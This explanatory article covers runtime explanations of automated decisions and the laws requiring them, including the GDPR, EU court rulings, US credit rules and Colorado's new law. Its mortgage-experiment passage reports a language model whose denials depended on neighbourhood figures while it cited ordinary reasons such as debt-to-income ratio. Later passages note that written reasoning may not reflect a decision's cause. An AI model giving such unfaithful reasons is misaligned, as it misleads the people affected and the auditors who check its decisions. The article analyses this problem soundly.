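# Explaining automated decisions at runtime: inputs, policy rules and confidence

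## What a runtime explanation is

A runtime explanation is an account of a single automated decision that the system produces and stores when it makes the decision. It includes the inputs that affected the decision, the policy rules that applied and the system's confidence in the result. "Policy" here means the written rules that the decision must follow, such as the eligibility rules for a benefit or the content policy of a website. People who receive these accounts often have little other information about the decision. For example, California counties must send a notice with the legal basis for every approval, denial, reduction or termination of food assistance. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), that notice is often the only public justification of how the agency applied its rules. US lenders that refuse credit must send a similar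 document, called an adverse action notice, with the principal reasons for the refusal.

General documentation describes how a system works, whereas a runtime explanation concerns a specific decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew this distinction in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, written before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. In their credit scoring example, a lender can tell an applicant before any decision what types of data the system considers and what the score is for. The lender has to wait until after the decision to tell her what score she got, which of her data went into it and how much weight each item carried. They make an exception for simple, fully disclosed models, where she could in principle work out her result in advance. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance issued jointly by the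 ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, similarly separates process-based explanations, which concern a system's design and governance, from outcome-based ones, which concern a particular case. It asks organisations to document both. The guidance has been under review since a new data law was enacted in June 2025.

An explanation that someone reconstructs months later may also concern a single decision, but by then the model version, the policy threshold or a database entry may have changed. A rerun shows what the system would decide now. To avoid this problem, a system can keep a decision record, the stored data that staff or software use to write every version of the explanation. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) gives a sample layout with fields for each input and the version of its source, a fingerprint of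 the configuration then in force, the policy decision, the final output after any human override, and the time. For sensitive inputs, the record can hold a hash, a code computed from the value, instead of the value. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that a reader should be able to understand the decision from a single record created when the decision was issued. The paper mostly concerns decisions about objects such as images and dataset items, but this requirement also applies to decisions about people.

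The choice of what to record matters more than the amount recorded. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a software agent may use a certain tool only with the user's prior approval. If the record has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. *Brain API* (2026) describes an engine that chooses among permitted actions, and compares its decision record with the log of an ordinary admission checker, a program that accepts or rejects one request at a time. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the record and two from the log. The comparison somewhat favors the engine, since two of the questions concern rejected alternatives, which an admission checker never receives. A second result is more useful to people building such records. The test re-derived the engine's choice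 from the record alone in 10 of 10 cases. This confirms that the choice follows from what the engine recorded, but the test would not catch an input that the engine recorded incorrectly.

### Three kinds of decision-maker

A true account is easiest to give when the decision was made by a rule system, a program that takes a fixed list of facts and returns "allow" or "deny". The system also needs a convention for combining its rules. Under the common deny-overrides convention, a request succeeds only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) codes the US rules for admission to public housing in this form, using ten features with 2,304 possible combinations of values. A computer can check every combination, so it can list every rule that barred a given applicant and compute exact counterfactuals, which state what change in the inputs would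 have changed the decision.

A scored model is a trained model that turns a person's data into a number, which the system compares with a threshold. A typical example is the fraud detector in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which combines 250 decision trees over 87 features, including location signals, device fingerprints and recent account activity, and scores about 4.2 million transactions a day. It blocks a transaction when the score is too high, rather than when a single rule fires. The usual explanation is an attribution, which divides the model's output among the inputs that contributed to it. The detector has 200 milliseconds to prepare the features, compute the score and explain it, which rules out slow methods.

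*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes the question of whether an explanation derives from the deciding model or from a surrogate, a second model that stands in for it. This matters when judging an attribution, because one computed on a surrogate strictly describes only the surrogate. A fraud score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of fraud only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out correct.

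Language models that read documents and apply a policy are the hardest of the three to explain. The input is free text, so there is no fixed list of features to divide the result among, and no log entry shows that a rule fired. The model can write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes its answer. It can also write a rationale, which states the reasons for a decision whether or not those reasons produced it. Experiments are needed to test whether the chain of thought reports what caused the answer.

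Real systems often combine these. The California project encodes the eligibility statutes as formal rules and uses software to extract the facts of each case, and the agency's stated reason, from published appeal decisions. Arunkumar V describes the opposite order, increasingly common, in which a rule system decides and a language model then writes the explanation from the policy text and the request. Errors can enter wherever one component passes information to another. Suppose a language model misreads a bank balance and a rule system applies the correct limit to the wrong figure. The trace of the rules will be accurate but the decision will still be wrong, so the record has to show where the figure came from as well as how the rules were applied to it.

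### Four readers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argued that people's roles in relation to a machine-learning system shape their goals, and therefore what makes the system interpretable to them. It named six roles, including the operators who work with the system, the executors who act on its output, the decision-subjects and the examiners who audit the system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) instead lists users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Most readers of an explanation of a single decision fall into four groups.

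A person affected by an automated decision wants to know why it was made and what to do about it. She may need recourse, which is what she can change to get a different decision next time, or contestation, which is showing that the past decision was wrong and should be reversed. An applicant whose savings really are over the limit needs recourse. If the system misread an applicant's bank statement, she has nothing to change and needs to see the figure it used so that she can dispute it.

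A human reviewer has to decide, usually quickly, whether to let the decision stand. In the fraud system, analysts want feature-level explanations because these help them make accurate overrides faster. An auditor or regulator comes later, may look at thousands of cases, and checks whether each complied with the rules. To support this, the fraud system needs logs that reveal tampering and let an outsider trace the reasoning behind any blocked transaction. An engineer looks for faults and, according to *GFGE* (2026), may inspect data quality or the model's structure.

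One text will not suit all four readers. A table of 87 attributions might help an engineer find a broken feature, but it would be close to useless to a customer whose card has stopped working. All versions should still come from the same decision record. If the letter to the customer and the file for the regulator come from different records, they can give different reasons for the same decision, and nobody can tell which is true.

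### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what caused the decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that an explanation identify all causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another. Faithfulness does not require a transcript of every internal computation.

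A mortgage experiment shows how the reason given for a decision can differ from the factor that changed it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same loan applications twice, changing only the figures about the neighbourhood. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of a set of New York applications when the figures described a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% when they described a mostly White one, so the neighbourhood changed the decision in at least a fifth of the pairs. But the model had to choose its reasons from the nine standard codes for US mortgage denials, such as debt-to-income ratio and collateral, and only "other" could cover the neighbourhood. If the model cited the debt-to-income ratio, the denial would look ordinary to one of these applicants, even though the model had approved the same ratio with the other neighbourhood's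 figures.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that where explanations carry legal consequences, one that is plausible and unfaithful may be the worst of all. That seems right, because a strange explanation at least prompts someone to check. The US standards institute also keeps the two properties apart. Among the four principles in NIST (2021), one asks that explanations be understandable to their users and another that they correctly reflect the process that generated the output. (The remaining two ask that a system supply reasons at all, and that it operate only under the conditions for which its makers designed it and with sufficient confidence.)

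Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it. Checking whether it is faithful takes more work, and how much depends on the system that made the decision. An engineer can compare a rule system's explanation with its trace. Nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

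### Predicting, justifying and explaining a decision

A system can get a decision right, or write good reasons for it, without explaining it. Wang (2026) makes this argument in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about language models used to account for human decisions, such as why people accept one gamble and refuse another. For Wang, accuracy on choices the model has not seen supports the claim that it predicts decisions, and ratings from readers or experts support the claim that it writes plausible rationales. To claim that the model explains decisions, a researcher must say what its account is supposed to track and produce evidence that a system that only predicts decisions and writes fluent rationales would fail to match.

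Suppose a model predicts people's choices between gambles well and attributes them to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A system that was given the choices and explained them afterward could produce the same explanation. Better evidence for loss aversion would come from changing the reference point against which people count gains and losses, or from using pairs of gambles that separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk.

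An automated decision can also be correct, or come with a well-written rationale, without being explained. Under the housing rules that Arunkumar V coded, 2,292 of the 2,304 possible combinations lead to denial. A program that always answered "deny" would be right on 99.5% of the combinations, though not necessarily for the same share of real applicants, and would explain none of them. In one of Arunkumar V's test conditions, language models had to explain a denial after seeing only the request and the outcome, without the policy. The quality of their prose could not show that they had found the rule responsible.

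Wang's standard is in one respect easier to meet when a model explains its own decision, because the explanation has to describe that model's computation. When a language model explains a person's choice, being faithful to its own computation is not enough, because the explanation has to describe what went on in the person. The same problem arises when one model explains another system's decision. An engineer can also test an explanation of a machine's decision by changing an input it cites, running the system again and checking whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a choice a person has already made.

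Wang considers the reply that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision, and accepts it as a claim about usefulness to readers. For runtime explanations, even that usefulness is limited, because a person can hardly contest a decision effectively with a text that names the wrong cause. Wang also considers the point that people often make up accounts of their own choices afterwards, and answers that this is why psychologists treat such accounts as data to check.

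### The housing case

Suppose a family applies for public housing in the United States. A language model reads the family's bank statement and a property deed. It extracts net assets of $112,000 from the statement, assumed here to be the family's total, and from the deed, ownership of a home suitable to live in. A rule system receives these findings and denies the application. One rule excludes families with net assets above $100,000, and another excludes families that own a home suitable for them to live in. Each rule bars admission on its own, and no exception applies.

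The case follows an example in Arunkumar V's benchmark, and its rules are simplified versions of real ones. *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the federal regulation in the online eCFR, contains both bars. Under the regulation, a home counts as suitable unless the family shows otherwise, for example that it is too small or unsafe, and the property bar does not apply to a family that is offering the home for sale. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adjusts the asset limit every year, and *2026 HUD Inflation-Adjusted Values* puts it at $105,574. The illustration uses the base figure of $100,000, and $112,000 exceeds both. Under *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026), HUD will enforce these provisions from January 1, 2027, for all public housing agencies except two groups.

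## What the law requires an explanation to say

Several laws require organisations to explain automated decisions, including data protection law in Europe and credit law in the United States. New duties begin in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027. Some older federal rules don't mention automation but apply however an agency reaches its decision. They already require the housing agency in the example to promptly notify an ineligible applicant of the basis for its decision, and to hold an informal hearing if she asks for one.

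### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 25, 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. European regulators say in their guidelines that a decision still counts as solely automated if a reviewer routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result.

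Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The three articles use the same words but apply at different times. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person must inform her when it collects the data. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains the data elsewhere, as a credit agency does, normally has at most a month to inform her. Under Article 15, the person can ask at any time, including after a decision, and the controller has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex.

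### The debate over a right to explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether any of this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself. Article 22 lists the recital's other safeguards but omits this one. Goodman and Flaxman nevertheless argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation.

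Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting the explanation in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the recital. They also relied on the wording that Articles 13 and 15 share. A controller has to give Article 13 information before any decision exists, so "the logic involved" in that article can refer only to how the system works in general. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, a person who asks after a refusal gets the same general description.

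Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that a description of the system can be separated from an explanation of one decision as neatly as Wachter and colleagues supposed, because someone who knows a deterministic model's complete logic and inputs can derive the individual result. This is correct, but few loan applicants could derive a result from a model with hundreds of trees.

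### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, first had to settle who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. The question arose in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on December 7, 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the individual items and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

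The Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Much of the reasoning concerned a gap that SCHUFA's reading would have left, because only the lender would have had to explain the logic to the applicant, even though the agency knew it and the lender did not.

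Under the ruling, a company that sells scores may still have a duty to explain even when its customer formally signs off on the decision. The Court gave no percentage for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so cases where the score is one factor among several remain a matter for national courts. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, which a controller can breach even if nobody has objected.

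### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment or adequately explain why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision did not know what to order Dun & Bradstreet to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

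The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data the system used and how. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states in its headline that the person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her came about. The judgment settles the main point of the debate against Wachter and colleagues, at least for requests under Article 15. A general account of how the company scores people is not enough for someone who has already received a decision.

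The words "actually applied" also give companies a legal reason to keep a record of each decision, since an explanation based on rerunning the case on a retrained model would describe a procedure they did not apply to the customer.

The Court considered that it could be appropriate to give the person a counterfactual, which tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For instance, a company might say that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of one. The Court did not require counterfactuals. One counterfactual would not always be enough, since a statement about the address does not reveal what other data the company used or how it used them.

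Disclosing the algorithm does not satisfy a controller's duty to explain a decision, because the GDPR requires the information to be concise and intelligible. According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The information is meant to help the person understand and challenge the decision, and a page of coefficients would not help most people do either.

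Companies often answer requests like this one by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the ruling, a controller that believes the information contains a trade secret or another person's protected data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company must therefore have an explanation to submit, even if secrecy limits what the customer sees.

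In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The rewrite would also clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would give companies more room to automate, but the proposal has no effect unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling rests on a separate provision, the right of access in Article 15.

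### Consumer credit and the AI Act in the EU

Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which a human takes part. The first, Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, applies through national laws from November 20, 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and request a review. The directive sets no deadline in days for the explanation, but the creditor must inform her of a rejection without delay.

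Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and the Act's own list includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote, so a European version of the housing case could fall under Article 86 only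 because a language model read the bank statement.

It is uncertain whether someone could successfully invoke Article 86 before December 2027. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and appears to have kept its original date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the amendments postponed the rules for that category. A deployer would therefore be unwise to plan on the later date alone.

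### The Uber fine

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest recent penalty in this area, a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without human review. Uber's system had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

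The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Articles 22 and 13. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that there was no human review in those years.

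The Board says Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Even if the fine stands, it will give little guidance on how good an individual explanation has to be, because a better explanation to each driver would not have made up for the missing human review.

### Credit denials in the United States

Since 1977, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The requirement applies to adverse action, which includes denying an application and closing an account, whether a person or a program made the decision. A creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, or within 30 days of acting against an existing account. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that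 she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the creditor must supply them within 30 days of her request.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rejects a statement that the applicant failed to meet the creditor's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not omit a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find its connection with creditworthiness puzzling. There is no fixed number of reasons, although the commentary considers more than four unlikely to help. (How a lender picks the principal factors out of a model is a technical problem for the section on citing inputs.)

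The commentary does not require a creditor to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a creditor can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score from a consumer report to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on what this means for complex models. In 2022, it said that a creditor is not excused from the duty because its model is too complicated or opaque for it to identify the reasons. In 2023, it warned creditors against choosing the closest item on its sample checklist. If a creditor refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.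 A creditor that cut a credit line because of spending behaviour would likely have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation and may have made lenders less afraid of enforcement, but the statute, regulation and commentary that the circulars interpreted remained in place. The Bureau's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. They did not change the rules on adverse action notices.

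A lender could break these rules without noticing. If it used a model like those in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and the neighbourhood was a principal reason for a refusal, a notice that cited only the debt-to-income ratio would not describe the factors actually considered. The lender's own compliance staff might well see nothing wrong with it. (The lender might have a discrimination problem as well.)

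### Colorado's law and draft rules

Colorado's SB 26-189 extends the idea of an adverse action notice well beyond credit. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.

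A duty arises when that output "materially influences" the decision. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly enacted, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore still apply when a human makes the final choice. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days from the decision to send the person a plain-language description of it and of the technology's role. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

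The person can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. They may withhold trade secrets if they notify the person. Unlike the Court of Justice, the law does not require automatic referral to a court when they do. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must generally offer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

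The statute does not actually use the word "reasons" when it lists what the notice must contain. That requirement appears in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general's office filed on August 11. Like Regulation B, the draft calls for specific principal reasons and rejects a bare reference to internal policies. It goes further in several ways:

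- If a reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify both the inference and the data behind it.
- If a reason rests on a score, the notice must include the score. One example is a tenant who receives a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage and has to pay a larger deposit.
- If a fact led to automatic denial, the notice must disclose that fact.
- If information was missing, the notice must list what the deployer would need to make a decision.

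Under the August draft, a deployer would also be in violation merely by being unable to accurately explain the principal reasons why the technology materially influenced an adverse decision. The withdrawn 2022 circular contained a similar statement about credit, but the draft would also apply to employers and landlords.

In one of the draft's examples, which resembles the housing case, an organisation refuses someone help with the costs of buying a home. Its notice states that her income exceeds the program limit of $75,000, which is an automatic denial factor. If the housing agency were in Colorado and counted as a deployer, a similar notice would list two automatic denial factors: the family's net assets of $112,000 exceed the $100,000 limit, and the family owns a home suitable to live in. If the notice named only the assets, the family would think it could qualify by spending $12,000.

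These rules were still changing in the autumn. The Colorado Attorney General's official timetable, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, set deadlines of September 23 for a revised draft and October 26 for comments. The revised draft came out on October 6 with new rule numbers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The final rules, which the attorney general must adopt by January 1, had not appeared by then. The August wording is therefore a guide to what Colorado may require, and a builder would need to check the final text before relying on it.

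Crenshaw objects mainly to a presumption in the October draft, under which an output would count as a material influence if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That is a fair point about causation, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, including evidence of independent review. Only the deployer is in a position to have kept such evidence, so the presumption mainly hurts deployers without good records.

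The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude simple "if-then" cutoffs. That exclusion would cover the rule system in the housing case but perhaps not the language model that supplied its figures. The October draft would still require deployers to name each data source, such as a particular data broker, while the Chamber would prefer categories. The name is much more useful to a person refused because of somebody else's criminal record, since she needs to know where the error came from. Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft provisions would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

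Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1 unless a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to a May note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's earlier AI law, SB 24-205, on April 27, 2026. The legislature replaced that law less than three weeks later. The April order concerned the old law, and practitioners were still treating January 1 as the deadline as late as November 20.

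### California and the United Kingdom

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's regulations on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, with Colorado's. The two have the same compliance date, but California's apply more narrowly. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter studies a ranking, reads the applications and makes her own decision, the employer could fall outside California's rules, though in Colorado the ranking might still be a material influence.

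The California rules exempt businesses below certain size and data thresholds, and they do not cover insurance or public benefits. A covered business must give notice before or when it collects the data. The notice must include the categories of information that affect the output and the role of any human. The business gives the main explanation later, and only if the consumer asks for it. This explanation covers the system's purpose, how it processed her information to produce the output, the outcome, and how the business used the output. The business normally has 45 days to answer and can extend that once by another 45. It must also offer a way to opt out or a human appeal, subject to exceptions.

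The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026, an organisation can make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

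### The duties compared

The table collects the duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Who owes it | Required content | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Use of personal data for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Controller | Existence of such decisions, meaningful information about the logic, expected consequences | At collection; normally within a month if the data come from elsewhere | May 25, 2018 |
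| GDPR, Article 15 | The person's request | Controller, including a score provider on whose score others draw strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied, which data and how | One month, plus two if complex | May 25, 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Controller | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest; no explanation in the article itself | None fixed | May 25, 2018 |
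| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Request after a credit assessment involving automated processing | Creditor | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | None fixed | November 20, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk AI | Deployer | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | None fixed | Apparently August 2, 2026; related high-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
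| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Adverse action on credit | Creditor | Specific principal reasons | Generally 30 days from a completed application | 1977 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | Deployer | Decision, role of the technology, access to details of inputs, rights; draft rules add principal reasons | 30 days from the decision | January 1, 2027 |
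| California privacy regulations | Significant decision without human involvement; request for access | Covered business | Purpose, how the system processed the data, output, outcome and use | Notice by collection; 45 days for access, extendable to 90 | January 1, 2027 |
| UK GDPR as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement; request for access | Controller | Information about the decision; on request, meaningful information about the logic | None fixed for the decision; one month for access, extendable | February 5, 2026, for the new safeguards |

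Most of these laws pair the explanation with a way to challenge the decision, usually a human review. US credit law is the exception, since Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to reasons but not to an appeal. The explanations are also meant for ordinary people, so one that only an engineer could follow would fail under the GDPR and Colorado's plain-language requirement, even if it were complete.

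A lender in the United States or a deployer in Colorado must send a notice after an adverse decision without waiting for a request, so it needs a process that runs every time. Under Article 15 of the GDPR and in California, the person has to ask, so the organisation must be able to reconstruct the facts later. An American lender only has to name a factor, while a European controller has to explain how it used the data. A company that operates in both places could store the European level of detail for every decision and write the shorter American notice from the same record.

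None of the duties in the table requires a notice to cite the policy clause behind a decision by number, although benefits law sometimes does, as with California's food assistance notices. Nor do they require a confidence figure. US credit law and Colorado's draft rules come closest, with duties to disclose a score. A risk score of 82 out of 100 shows a tenant how the system ranked her, but not how likely the score or the decision is to be wrong.

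Several of the duties require the explanation to be true. The Court of Justice refers to the principles "actually applied", the commentary on Regulation B to the factors "actually considered or scored", and Colorado's August draft to an accurate account of the principal reasons. A plausible explanation that names the wrong factors fails all three. Yet none of these laws requires an account of a model's internal computation. The Court of Justice rejected a description of every step as unhelpful, and Colorado's definition of human review expressly leaves out source code and model weights. The laws require a faithful account of which facts counted and, in Europe, how. A rule system's trace can provide that account directly, but an organisation using a language model may owe a true statement of reasons that it has no established way of checking. In its case for the AI Act, the European Commission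 observes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

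## How a duty to explain differs from a method that raises accuracy

Developers adopted written reasoning in language models because it leads to more correct answers. That gain in accuracy does not establish that the reasoning is a true account of any particular decision. An organisation that owes people true reasons for a model's decisions therefore cannot assume that sending them this reasoning fulfils its duty.

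### How written reasoning raises accuracy

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word. If it writes out intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model can first work out that the third side is 13 cm, and then only has to add the three lengths.

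In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions before each question so that the model would write out its working too. This raised their largest model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18% to 57%. Other researchers found that year that telling a model to think step by step often worked without any examples.

The Google group then had the model answer each question many times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on the same problems to about 74%. Voting helps because correct chains end in the same answer, while wrong ones tend to end in different answers. But chains that agree on an answer may reach it for different reasons. Suppose a language model had to decide the housing application itself and wrote 40 chains. If 31 end in denial, 17 because of the family's assets and 14 because of its home, the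 vote produced the decision and no single chain explains it.

Developers can also train a model on rationales. In STaR, an early method from 2022, a model wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and researchers trained it further on the rationales that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it write a rationale leading to that answer. Some of the training rationales were therefore written to fit a known answer, and including them raised accuracy. The model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60% for the same model trained on answers alone. Today's reasoning models learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, and the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct.

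Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in 2024 and found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a gain on a task closer to automated decisions, applying written rules to the facts of a case. They sampled 16 responses to each question and had a separately trained scoring model choose one, instead of taking a vote. Accuracy was 72.6% with a single response and 82.5% with the response the scoring model chose.

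### Why a useful rationale can be a poor explanation

Accuracy is an average over many cases. A developer who raises it from 91% to 94% has succeeded, even if the new version gets a few people's decisions wrong that the old one got right. A duty to explain applies to each decision, so a US lender that sends true reasons to 94% of the applicants it refuses has still broken the rules for the other 6%.

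A duty to explain also needs a different test from a method that raises accuracy. A developer can measure accuracy by comparing the answer with the correct one, ignoring any text before the answer. To check an explanation, she has to compare that text with whatever caused the decision, even when the decision was right.

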